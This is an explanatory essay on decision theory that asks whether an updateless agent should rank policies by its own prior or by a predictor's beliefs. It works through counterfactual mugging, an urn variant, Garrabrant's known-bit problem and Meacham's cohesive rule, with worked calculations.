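# Whether to evaluate a policy by one's own prior or by a predictor's beliefs

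## How a policy is evaluated, and where the choice of beliefs enters

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know which situation it is in. The usual standard is expected utility. The agent scores how good the outcome would be in each possible situation (its utility), multiplies each score by the probability of that situation, and adds up the products. For most choices, it can evaluate each act separately this way. In a few problems, though, a second party, called a predictor and often named Omega, forecasts what the agent would do and rewards or punishes it accordingly. A predictor can react to what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises, so an agent that weighs only the act in front of it will miss some of the rewards and punishments its dispositions bring. It should instead rank policies, which are rules that fix what the agent does in each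 situation it might face.

An agent compares policies by multiplying their payoffs by probabilities, called the evaluating weights. The own-prior view holds that these weights should be the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it gave to the situations before it took some body of evidence into account. The predictor's-beliefs view holds that they should be the predictor's beliefs about the same situations. These beliefs may differ from the agent's prior, sometimes by enough to reverse the ranking of two policies.

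Newcomb's problem, the best-known predictor problem, does not raise the question of whose beliefs to use. In the problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through a version in which the predictor is right three times in four. The policy of taking one box is then worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and the policy of taking both is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. Philosophers still disagree about which to take. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what the agent should expect given that it performs the act, and favours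 one box. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it brings about, and favours both, since the boxes are already full or empty. But every probability in the calculations describes how the predictor responds to the policy, and there is no coin toss or hidden fact to which the agent and the predictor might assign different probabilities.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduces a coin toss. Omega is honest and can predict what the agent would do in circumstances that never occur. It tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the setup and asks for the $100.

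Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying Omega. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot earn it a reputation with Omega. It learned of the game and the toss at the same moment, so it had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. The coin is deterministic, so no other version of the agent collects the prize in a parallel world.

Write h for the weight on heads. A policy of paying earns $10,000 with weight h and loses $100 with weight 1 − h:

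10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100

A policy of refusing earns nothing either way, so paying is better when 10,100h exceeds 100, which means h is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. With a fair coin, h is one half and paying is worth $4,950, which is Nesov's figure. An agent that has seen the coin land tails and uses its present beliefs sets h to 0, so it values paying at −$100.

The disagreement over whether to pay is therefore about which h to use. Paying is ex ante optimal, meaning best in expectation as judged before the evidence arrives. Judged afterwards, it only gives $100 to a stranger. One commenter under Nesov's post argued for paying by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. In that case Omega would come to apologise, explaining that it would have handed over $10,000 but its simulation showed the agent refusing to pay. The agent would then wish it were the sort that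 pays, and before the toss this outcome was as likely as the actual one. Another commenter saw no reason to go back to before the toss and asked, "why are you using your old prior instead of your current posterior?" A posterior is a prior updated on the evidence. The reply was that one should act as one's past self would have committed to act in the present situation, but this doesn't specify how far in the past that self is or what it believes.

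Causal and evidential decision theory both refuse to pay once the agent knows how the coin landed, but both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates how early by supposing that Omega scans the agent at some moment and later runs the scan to make its prediction. An evidential agent will agree to pay at any time before it learns how the coin landed. A causal agent will agree only before the scan, because afterwards it reasons that nothing it does can alter the copy, even if it hasn't yet learned the result. (Both verdicts assume that the agent gives no credence to being the copy itself.) An agent that would agree early but refuse later is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that if it could commit itself early, it would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes in the moment. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem,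 people generally agree that an agent able to commit itself in advance should do so, but disagree about what an agent that did not commit should do.

### Updateless choice

One response to the inconsistency is to stop changing the weights. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first stated what is now called updateless decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Updateless decision theories* (2016) defines the family as theories that maximise over policies, instead of updating on sense inputs and then selecting an action. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by a fixed prior and keeps to it after new evidence arrives, so it pays Omega.

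Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule as a formula. With Π for the set of available policies, u for utility and p for the agent's prior, the chosen policy π* is

π* = argmax over π in Π of E_p(u | π* = π)

The formula uses the prior p to calculate the expected utility of each policy, supposing that the agent has that policy, and selects the policy with the highest result. Demski and colleagues use p for the agent's own subjective beliefs, which makes the formula an instance of the own-prior view. The maximisation would work equally well with another distribution in place of p, so anyone who wants to use the agent's prior needs an argument beyond the formula itself.

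An updateless agent still responds to what it observes, though the word "updateless" can suggest otherwise. Its policy can prescribe one action on tails and another on heads, and it then has to see how the coin landed to carry the policy out. The weights it uses to evaluate policies stay fixed whatever it observes.

Ranking whole policies also matters. Dai's first version picked the best response to each observation separately, which fails when the responses have to match. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on the other face. If its prior makes it likely that it would choose $10 on the other face, an agent using the first version chooses $10 as well. An agent using Dai's later version chooses both responses together and gets $20. The formula above is the later version,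 and the dispute about weights also concerns whole policies.

An agent looking for its best policy needs a prior over which predictors it is likely to meet, as well as over how their coins will land. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined No-mega, which pays $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega and nothing to agents that would have paid. Suppose that No-mega turns up with probability p (here a plain number, no longer the prior) and Omega with probability 1 − p. On Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below 99/299, or about one third. Another commenter, using stakes of 1 and 10, put the threshold at 9/29. Others replied that in the problem as stated Omega has already appeared, so No-mega is no longer a serious possibility. They may well be right, but their reply adjusts the weights for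 Omega's appearance and not for the result of the toss, and anyone who does this needs to explain which facts should change the weights and which should not.

### Two roles for the predictor's beliefs

P is the agent's prior and Q is the predictor's beliefs. Q can affect the value of a policy in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

The uncontroversial way for a predictor's beliefs to enter the evaluation is through its behaviour. A predictor that acts on its beliefs would act differently if it believed something else, and the agent should allow for that. Scott Garrabrant's card game, which LessWrong describes as a variant of counterfactual mugging, is an example. Player A draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Player B. B can predict A's policy almost perfectly but cannot see a card that A keeps hidden. B then announces an honest probability that the card is high. A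 loses more the more confident B is of a high card, from nothing if B is certain that the card is low to a dollar if B is certain that it is high.

Suppose A's loss in dollars is the square of the probability B announces for a high card. If A's policy is to show low cards, A loses nothing when the card is low. But B knows the policy and so takes a hidden card to be high, which costs A the full dollar. If A's policy is never to show a card, B learns nothing from a hidden one and announces B's prior. Suppose B's prior for a high card is 0.6 and A's is 0.3. Then never showing a card costs A 0.6 × 0.6 = $0.36, whether the card is high or low.

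| A's policy | Loss if high | Loss if low | Expected loss by A's prior (0.3) | Expected loss by B's beliefs (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Never show | $0.36 | $0.36 | $0.36 | $0.36 |

Showing low cards is better by A's prior, and never showing is better by B's beliefs. The $0.36 comes from B's 0.6 and is the same in every column. A should count it because it determines how much money changes hands, and the own-prior view and the predictor's-beliefs view agree on this. They disagree about which of the last two columns A should use.

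In general terms, let w range over the possible situations, let r be the predictor's response to the policy, and let U(w, policy, r) be the agent's utility in situation w given both. The own-prior view ranks policies by

Σ P(w)·U(w, policy, r)

and the predictor's-beliefs view ranks them by

Σ Q(w)·U(w, policy, r)

The response r is the same in both sums, so if Q helps determine r, it does so in both. The sums differ only in the first factor.

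Cooper and colleagues also separate these two things in their formal definition of a decision problem. The definition includes an initial distribution over the states in which the problem might start, and a dependence function, which takes the agent's policy as input and gives the behaviour of every part of the environment that depends on that policy, including predictors. A policy's ex ante expected utility is the average utility of the final state when the starting state is drawn from the initial distribution and the predictor behaves as the dependence function prescribes. The effect of a predictor's beliefs on its behaviour belongs in the dependence function. Whether those beliefs should also serve as the initial distribution is a separate question, and the expected utility can be calculated either way.

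Q can have the first role without the second. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers a predictor that gives even odds to a bit whose value the agent already knows. In that case, the remedy for an ordinary Bayesian agent is to choose its policy by its own prior over the bit.

### The urn

The choice between P and Q makes no difference in Nesov's problem, because Omega and the agent both assign probability one half to heads. Even if their probabilities differed, they would seldom disagree about whether to pay, because the reward is so much larger than the cost. An agent who assigns 0.3 to heads values the policy of paying at $2,930, and a predictor who assigns 0.6 values it at $5,960, so both favor paying. They disagree only if one assigns heads a probability below 1/101 and the other assigns one above it. For a cost C and a reward R, this threshold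 is C/(R + C), so making the cost and reward more equal moves it closer to one half, where ordinary differences of opinion can lead to different choices.

MBlume (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, made both changes at once. An urn holding either a red or a blue marble replaces the coin, and Omega looks at the marble. If it is red, Omega gives the agent 1,000 units of utility, on the usual condition that it predicts the agent would have given Omega 1,000 had the marble been blue. If it is blue, Omega asks the agent for 1,000. The agent has spent considerable time trying to work out the colour, and its estimate has risen and fallen over its life. Unknown to the agent, a community of enthusiasts has also been collecting evidence, including the agent's own estimates, and running a prediction market on the colour. Omega now shows the agent a chart of the market's prices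 over the past few years. MBlume asks which of this information should go into the probability the agent uses in its calculation.

With weight h on red, the policy of paying is worth

1,000h − 1,000(1 − h) = 2,000h − 1,000

and the threshold is exactly one half. MBlume gives no estimates, so take some for illustration. Let the agent's prior for red be 0.3, and let the predictor have put red at 0.6 when it settled on the deal, before it looked in the urn. By the agent's prior the policy of paying is worth −400. By the predictor's beliefs it is worth +200. A younger self that gave the colours even odds would be indifferent, and a market price of 0.55 would make the policy worth +100. The marble, the stakes and Omega's powers of prediction are the same throughout. An agent that is wholly convinced by the case for paying Nesov's Omega still does not know whether to pay this one.

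The replies to *Counterfactual Mugging v Subjective Probability* did not settle the matter. One commenter thought it obvious that the agent should use the probability it believes now, which already takes in its past estimates and anything learned from the market. Taken literally, this gives the wrong result for anyone who would pay Nesov's Omega. By the time Omega asks for payment, it has told the agent that the marble is blue, so the agent's probability of red is 0 and it refuses. The same reasoning would make it refuse in the original problem. Another commenter saw the difficulty and replied that the relevant probability is conditional on the toss having taken place, not on the agent being asked for money. On this view, a look into the urn after Omega has revealed the colour "doesn't count". This rules out evidence from the urn, but it does not tell the agent what to do with the market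 chart, which it also sees for the first time when Omega arrives and which gives only partial evidence of the colour.

Yudkowsky had described the general difficulty a day before MBlume's post, in a passage that a commenter quotes in the same discussion. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, then carry out that decision despite knowing. He could explain informally why this was right in Nesov's case, but he had no general algorithm for it, because he could not say formally how a decision made in one state of knowledge should depend on the decision he would make in another.

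Evaluating a policy by the predictor's beliefs, as with the agent's, requires specifying when those beliefs were held. Once Omega has looked in the urn, it is certain of the colour. If the marble is blue, Omega then gives red a weight of 0, and anyone who evaluates policies by those beliefs will refuse. The +200 was calculated from Omega's beliefs before it looked. But "before it looked" covers a long period, during which Omega's opinion may have changed as much as the agent's.

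On either view, it remains unclear which beliefs an agent should use to evaluate its policies. What it would have wanted to commit to depends on what it believed, and the instruction to be updateless doesn't specify those beliefs. The agent could use its beliefs from just before the toss, from its childhood, or from an imaginary state in which it knew nothing. It may need a set of beliefs that nobody has ever held. In Nesov's story, the agent learns about the deal and the tails result together, so it never knew about the deal without knowing how the coin landed. It has to construct that state of partial knowledge by keeping some of what it now knows and deleting the rest. With a logical coin, where a mathematical fact such as the parity of a distant digit of pi replaces the toss, it also has to delete some of its knowledge of arithmetic.

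Earlier beliefs also have no special authority just because they came first. People come to think that some of their childhood beliefs, such as religious ones, were badly mistaken, and few would let those beliefs determine what they do with their money now. The agent at the urn may feel the same about the estimate it held at twenty. It could use the prior it would endorse on reflection, but that prior may differ from both the one it started with and Omega's.

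## The case for the agent's own prior

The agent at the urn gives red a probability of 0.3, while Omega gave red 0.6 when it decided on the deal. The agent has an obvious reason to evaluate the deal by 0.3, since that is how likely it thinks red is. Four arguments build on this reason to defend the own-prior view. All four face the same difficulty, because an agent's beliefs change over time and anyone who holds the view has to choose which stage of those beliefs to use.

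### What other weights cost

Write V_P(π) for the expected utility of a policy π by the agent's prior P, including whatever the predictor does in response to π. Let π_P be the policy that is best by P and π_Q the policy that is best by the predictor's beliefs Q. Nothing scores higher by P than π_P, so

V_P(π_P) − V_P(π_Q) ≥ 0

By its own prior P, an agent that evaluates policies by Q expects to lose the difference in value between π_P and π_Q. At the urn, π_P is to refuse, which is worth 0, and π_Q is to pay, which is worth −400, so the agent expects to lose 400 by using Omega's weights. In Garrabrant's card game, player A expects to lose $0.30 by showing low cards and $0.36 by never showing a card, so using B's weights costs A six cents. In Nesov's problem the agent loses nothing by using the predictor's weights, because paying is the better policy under both sets of weights.

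Since V_P already includes the predictor's rewards and punishments, an agent that switches to Q gets nothing in return for the loss. The agent can also foresee this loss. If a device could permanently commit it to one policy, it would choose π_P, and it would give up as much as 400 to stop someone else from choosing π_Q.

The argument's weak point is that it uses P to calculate the loss. By Omega's beliefs, paying is worth +200 and refusing is worth 0, so using the agent's weights leads to a loss instead. Nobody who already distrusts P will mind a loss that appears only when P is used. Still, the argument does show that an agent can't think red has a 0.3 chance, care only about utility, and also want to evaluate the deal by 0.6. A critic has to challenge the 0.3 itself. If the critic succeeds, the agent will change its probability and will again be evaluating the deal by its own beliefs.

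The argument also applies only while the agent holds P. If the agent in Nesov's problem made no commitment before the toss, it needs another reason to act on beliefs it has given up.

### Why an agent rates its own beliefs highest

The calculation above concerns one deal at a time. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a more general argument that applies even to an agent that doesn't yet know what deals it will face. He argues that an agent that cares only about practical results should value a degree of belief by the decisions it would lead to.

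In his example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she gets −1 with the umbrella and −4 without it. If it stays dry, she gets −2 with it and 0 without it. If she assigns probability x to rain, her expected payoff is x − 2 with the umbrella and −4x without it, so she takes it if x is above 2/5. Her choice depends only on which side of 2/5 her belief falls, so beliefs of 0.1 and 0.3 are equally good for this decision.

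Now suppose that Alice doesn't know which decisions will depend on her belief about rain. Each has its own threshold, and a belief that is a little off will be on the wrong side of some of them. She can average the resulting losses over all the thresholds she might face, giving more weight to those that are likely or have high stakes. This produces two penalties for a belief y: S(y, 1), which applies if it rains, and S(y, 0), which applies if it doesn't. Such a pair is a scoring rule. The rule is proper if, for every probability x, the expected penalty

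x·S(y, 1) + (1 − x)·S(y, 0)

is at its lowest when y = x, and strictly proper if every other y does worse. Levinstein uses a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1989 to show that penalties of this practical kind are always proper. They are strictly proper if the agent thinks it might face any threshold at all between 0 and 1.

The Brier score, which is the squared distance between the belief and the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), is strictly proper. It suits an agent that gives every threshold the same importance. Applied to the urn, it gives these results:

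| Belief used for red | Penalty if red | Penalty if blue | Expected penalty for an agent at 0.3 | Expected penalty for an agent at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The agent expects a penalty of 0.21 from its own belief and 0.30 from Omega's. Omega, whose belief is 0.6, also prefers its own. Some other measures of accuracy don't lead each to prefer its own belief. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, an agent at 0.3 would expect a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4y from a belief y, which is lowest at y = 0. It would then have to consider certainty that the marble is blue better than its own belief.

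Levinstein's average covers the urn decision. In his notation, a decision has a threshold q and stakes W. An agent who acts as if the event will happen loses qW if it doesn't, and one who acts as if it won't loses (1 − q)W if it does. So an agent with probability x who acts on a belief on the other side of q expects to lose W × |q − x| more than by acting on x. For the urn, q is 1/2 and W is 2,000, so the extra loss is 2,000 × 0.2 = 400, as before.

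Levinstein assumes that the events do not depend on what the agent does or believes. This assumption still allows for some predictors, because the colour of the marble doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and one can treat the policies as the acts. A predictor that rewards beliefs directly is harder to accommodate. Suppose Omega gave 10,000 to anyone who evaluated the deal using a probability of 0.6. An agent whose own probability is 0.3 would then do well to use 0.6. But it would reach that conclusion using its own probabilities, so even here it has no reason to treat Omega's beliefs as the final standard.

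Timing is a bigger problem for Levinstein's argument, which favours P over Q only while the agent believes P and gives it no reason to go back to P afterwards. The agent ranks the beliefs it has now above any others it could name. Once it has seen a blue marble, its probability of red is 0, and by the same reasoning it ranks 0 above 0.3. Levinstein also draws on Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's result that updating on evidence minimises the expected penalty, and on I. J. Good's result that free information never has negative expected value. Good's result doesn't apply to Nesov's problem, where free information has negative expected value because Omega's reward depends on what the agent would do after learning how the coin landed. An agent that updates on tails will refuse, so the deal is worth nothing to it, but it would be worth $4,950 if Omega took the agent's answer before revealing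 the toss. The argument also allows an agent to prefer the beliefs of a better informed party when it doesn't yet know what they are.

### Priors as degrees of caring

An agent that regards its prior as expressing what it values would have a reason to keep using that prior after the evidence arrives. Expected utility multiplies each possible world's weight by the utility of what happens there, and only the product affects the choice. An agent that neglects a world because it thinks the world unlikely can therefore make the same choices as one that neglects it because it doesn't much care what happens there.

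Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compares four accounts of the weights. They may be beliefs about which possible world is the real one. If all possible worlds are real, they may be beliefs about which of them the agent is in. They may measure how real each world is. Or all the worlds may be real, and the weights may express how much the agent cares about each. Dai objects to the first three because an agent's original weights are supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any particular set contains some information, and it isn't clear where that information came from. Appealing to evolution doesn't solve this, because evolution would need a starting point of its own. He leans towards the fourth because it tolerates arbitrariness best, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

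On this account, an agent that adopts the predictor's weights takes on part of its values. The algebra is short. Wherever P(w) is above zero,

Q(w)·U(w) = P(w)·[Q(w)/P(w)]·U(w)

so an agent that switches from P to Q behaves exactly like one that keeps P and multiplies its utility in each world by Q(w)/P(w). At the urn, the multiplier is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for red and 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, for blue. The agent would be acting as though a unit of utility mattered three and a half times as much with a red marble as with a blue one. If its own weights already express how much it cares about the two worlds, it has no reason to accept this.

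A similar idea appears in the philosophy of quantum mechanics. On the Everett interpretation, every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, which makes it hard to say what an agent could be uncertain about beforehand. *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* argues that the agent should care about all her future branches, and that the probabilities in the decision theory can represent how much she cares about each. This claim is about a rational agent, so it doesn't follow that she may distribute her concern however she likes.

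A commenter under Dai's post worried about this freedom, asking why, if no fact settles which world is real, they shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about the worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that the commenter doesn't do this because it isn't their actual prior, just as people don't rewrite their utility functions to assign infinite utility to everything. He then asked whether the commenter would put all their money into lottery tickets if they saw a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. If not, he argued, they already care more about simple worlds, which behave in regular ways. The commenter thought this was a good point, but suggested that a lifetime of unfulfilled wishes was evidence about which world they were in.

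The caring account may be right about an agent's most basic weights, but it fits badly with the numbers in these problems. The agent at the urn arrived at 0.3 by trying to find out the colour. If it had misread a report, it would want to correct the number, and nobody would call the correction a change in its values. Only the part of the 0.3 that comes from the agent's original weights could be a matter of caring. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) is sympathetic to treating probabilities as the odds at which a person would bet, and he notes that bets often mix probability with value, since ten dollars is worth little in a world with hyperinflation. But he thinks that someone who gives even odds to Bigfoot standing in the next room has made a mistake, unlike someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla.

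### Meacham's rule

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers agents that would have committed themselves but never got the chance. One of his cases is Satan's Apple, from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another. The first is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses 10 by being expelled from Eden. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so by the usual standards she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she would take only finitely many pieces and stay in Eden.

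Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that nothing is wrong with Eve's standards, and that she is merely unlucky that she can't bind herself. Meacham disagrees. He argues that even if Eve would be fine in a situation where she could bind herself, that doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in this one. The excuse would work if every rule failed her, but some don't, including one he constructs, under which an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do.

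The rule evaluates comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an available act to every decision problem, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences (its degrees of belief), its current utilities and the acts open to it. Meacham defines the cohesive expected utility of a strategy as

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

Here ic is the agent's initial credence function, iu is its initial utility function, and the sum runs over all possible worlds wᵢ. ic(wᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial credence in wᵢ on the supposition that it follows the strategy. This supposition can be evidential or causal, so the rule has two versions. The agent should perform the act prescribed by a strategy that maximises this sum.

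Under the rule, an agent whose initial credence in heads is one half should pay Nesov's Omega, whether or not it ever promised to. An agent whose initial credence in red is 0.3 should refuse at the urn. The predictor's beliefs can affect ic(wᵢ : CS), because they affect what happens to an agent with a given strategy, but the rule doesn't use them as weights. A second version of the rule uses current utilities and allows for an agent that is unsure what its initial credences were. The agent calculates the strategy's expected utility under each candidate for ic, then averages the results, weighting each by how likely it now thinks that candidate is.

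Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences instead of its current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, then anyone asking this is assuming that the standard theory is right. If it means following the cohesive rule, then the agent is already being reasonable. Meacham says that the rule is supported by the intuitively correct answers it gives in cases such as Satan's Apple. This is a fair reply, but it makes support for the rule depend on intuitions about cases, and many people's intuition about counterfactual mugging is that they should keep the $100. Meacham also acknowledges that the rule has some odd consequences. For example, it implies that an alcoholic should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects to give in once she is there.

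Unlike the ex ante argument and Levinstein's argument, Meacham's rule requires an agent to keep using old beliefs after the evidence arrives. How much this helps the own-prior view depends on what "initial" means.

### Which prior is the agent's own

Meacham considers three meanings of "initial credences". They could be the first credences the agent ever had, though he admits that this choice seems arbitrary. They could be the agent's ur-priors, the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence. Or they could be the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Meacham prefers ur-priors to first credences, but an agent may never have held its ur-priors, and on an objective Bayesian view every agent has the same ones. When he extends his rule to coordination between different agents, he uses a single objective ur-prior for everyone, which avoids "the awkward task of selecting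 an agent to get priors from". An agent choosing between P and Q faces this same task, and this version of the rule does not use either party's actual beliefs as the standard.

Even without ur-priors, an agent has an early prior and later, better informed ones. The choice between them often makes no difference. Suppose the agent began with even odds on the colour of the marble and then ran a test that gets the colour right 70% of the time. The test indicated blue, which lowered the agent's probability of red to 0.3. Suppose also that Omega's reward is now 1,100, the payment is still 1,000, and Omega decides on the reward by considering what the agent would do if the marble were blue and the test result were the same. Under the early prior, paying regardless of the test result is worth 50, but paying only after a red result is worth 235, so the agent should refuse after a blue result. It should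 also refuse under the later prior, since paying is then worth 0.3 × 1,100 − 0.7 × 1,000 = −370.

Now suppose that Omega imagines the whole history again, including the test, but with a blue marble. The imagined test indicates red only 30% of the time, so an agent that pays only after a result of red will rarely earn the reward. By the early prior, that policy is now worth 15, while paying regardless of the result is still worth 50. The agent should therefore pay even after a result of blue by the early prior, but paying is still worth −370 by the later one. Both priors are the agent's own, and they conflict because Omega's reward now depends on what the agent would do after test results it didn't get.

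The anti-mugger problem has the same structure, and it threatens the standard answer to counterfactual mugging itself. An anti-mugger is a predictor like No-mega, which rewards agents that would refuse Omega. In the online exchange *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, the opening poster asked whether an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) would pay at all if nobody stipulated which predictors its prior contained. One participant replied that thought experiments normally specify the prior. A real agent would presumably use a broad prior, such as the universal prior, which favours worlds that a short computer program can generate. It would pay the mugger because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers.

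Even if Omega is somewhat more likely than No-mega, paying may not be the better policy. On Nesov's stakes, the threshold of about one third for No-mega means that Omega has to be roughly twice as likely. Only the ratio matters, so both probabilities could be one in a trillion or less. If No-mega's reward were $1,000,000, the ratio would have to exceed 202. The agent can't avoid this tradeoff by paying Omega and behaving differently towards No-mega, because No-mega's reward depends on what the agent would do if it met Omega. The poster also said that the probabilities of muggers and anti-muggers are not the only quantities that matter, and doubted that anyone knows enough to say which policy an updateless agent would choose for a given prior.

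There is also no obvious way to set the ratio. The universal prior measures the length of programs in some programming language, and Matolcsi points out that an odd enough language could give a short description to almost anything, including the claim that Bigfoot is in the next room. The usual defence is that the choice of language changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor, which enough evidence will overcome. An agent that evaluates policies by its first prior can't rely on this defence, because no amount of evidence changes its weights on Omega and No-mega. Matolcsi adds that the universal prior gives a lot of weight to simulations whose creators want to influence the agent's choices, so an agent that uses it has to consider many strange parties besides these two.

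Another participant in the exchange thought that none of this should affect the verdict on counterfactual mugging. They argued that a thought experiment tests one feature of a decision theory, and that this one makes Omega trustworthy so that the agent can disregard other situations. If a universal prior turned out to favour anti-muggers, one should change the thought experiment. This is a good defence of Nesov's problem as a test, but it is less useful to an agent that actually meets Omega and wants to know what to do given its own prior.

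The poster answered that Omega can inspire trust only after the agent has met it, and asked why an agent that updates on the meeting shouldn't also update on the toss. If the agent doesn't update, it only matters which policy is best by its original prior, which includes anti-muggers. The usual expected value of $4,950 for paying is calculated from a later prior, one updated on Omega's appearance but not on the toss. If the original prior gives anti-muggers enough weight, then by that prior an agent can expect to lose by moving to the later one. Someone who holds the own-prior view because of the ex ante argument would have to count that loss against the move, and would then have to refuse Nesov's Omega.

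## The case for the predictor's beliefs

An agent could avoid the conflict between its earlier and later priors by multiplying its payoffs by the predictor's probabilities, instead of searching its own past for a prior. The predictor forecasts the agent's policy from some definite state of knowledge. Unlike the agent's childhood opinions, that state is part of the decision problem.

No author seems to have defended the predictor's-beliefs view as a general theory. The case for it comes from a handful of problems in which the agent does worse because of what it knows. The people who discussed these problems mostly hoped to solve them in some other way.

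### An agent that knows more than its predictor

Omega, the predictor, usually knows at least as much as the agent. In the second half of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes a problem in which the agent knows something the predictor doesn't, the value of a bit b. The predictor is far more powerful than the agent in every other respect, but it gives b = 0 and b = 1 a probability of one half each. The agent can take 5 or 10 units of utility. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the 5 if b had been 0.

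Suppose the reward is 100. The agent then has four policies to choose from.

| Policy | Total if b = 0 | Total if b = 1 | Expected total at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 5 if b = 0, and 10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 10 if b = 0, and 5 if b = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The second policy is easily the best at even odds. If b = 1 has weight q, the policy is worth 5 + 105q, so it beats always taking the 10 when q is above 1/21.

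An agent that decides after learning b takes the 10 either way. If b is 0, the reward is out of reach and 10 is more than 5. If b is 1, the agent would like the predictor to expect it to take the 5 when b is 0, but it can't act in that case. The predictor foresees this, so the agent never gets the reward. Practice doesn't help in Garrabrant's full version, where the agent meets an endless series of these problems, each with a new random bit. Whenever it experiments with taking the 5 while b is 0, it ends up with 5 less, because any benefit would have come in the case where b is 1. If the agent could foresee this before learning b, it would want to commit to taking the 5 or replace its decision theory.

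Garrabrant thinks the problem is common, even though it looks contrived. People who have no secret sometimes refuse to answer questions, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that their silence gives nothing away when they do have one. The problem also comes up often in poker, where a player with a weak hand has to bet as part of a policy that also covers the strong hands her opponent thinks she may hold.

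When the agent makes its choice, the predictor is the only party that still gives b even odds. An agent that used those odds would value the second policy at 57.5 and follow it, without having to remember or reconstruct its earlier state. This is the simplest argument for the predictor's-beliefs view, but Garrabrant doesn't make it. He instead uses the agent's prior over b, which leads to the same policy if it gives b = 1 a probability above 1/21. If that probability is only 0.02, the second policy is worth 7.1 by the agent's prior, and the agent should always take the 10. The known-bit problem therefore gives the agent a reason to set aside what it knows about b, but no reason to use the predictor's one half in particular.

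The argument is stronger for an agent that has no prior to return to. Garrabrant's agent is a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet prove. It runs an imaginary market in which many simple programs, called traders, bet on the statements, and it uses the prices as its probabilities. A Bayesian agent's beliefs consist of a prior and some evidence, so one can remove the evidence and recover the prior. Garrabrant says that an inductor's beliefs can't be separated this way, and that one attempt to build an inductor whose beliefs can be has failed for this purpose. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list combining updateless choice with uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem. They point out that an agent smaller than its environment can't hold even one complete hypothesis about it, and so has to revise its beliefs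 in ways that aren't Bayesian. Such an agent may have no prior to use, whereas the predictor gives b a definite probability of 1/2.

### A coin made of arithmetic

Counterfactual mugging also involves uncertainty about mathematics when a logical coin replaces the toss. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* uses the parity of the millionth digit of pi as the coin and gives an argument for paying, based on a problem of Dai's. An AI has to write a program that will face the mugging in its place. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI will keep whatever the program wins. The result depends only on whether the program pays when Omega asks, so writing one that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers the two parities equally likely, the bet has an expected value of $4,950,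 and the AI should write a program that pays.

The program will later prove that the digit is even and will have to pay anyway. An AI that does the calculation itself, without building a successor, should also pay, since otherwise it would want to replace itself with something that would. The post describes this result as startling, because it seems to commit the AI to a permanent prior over mathematical statements and to bargains that benefit copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

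The even odds in this argument are the AI's own, from when it wrote the program. An agent that could always compute the digit was never ignorant of it, so it can't appeal to such odds. One commenter made this point about a coin as simple as the statement that 1 differs from itself, arguing that an agent would have known the answer in advance and would never have committed to paying, so it isn't clear that an updateless agent should pay either.

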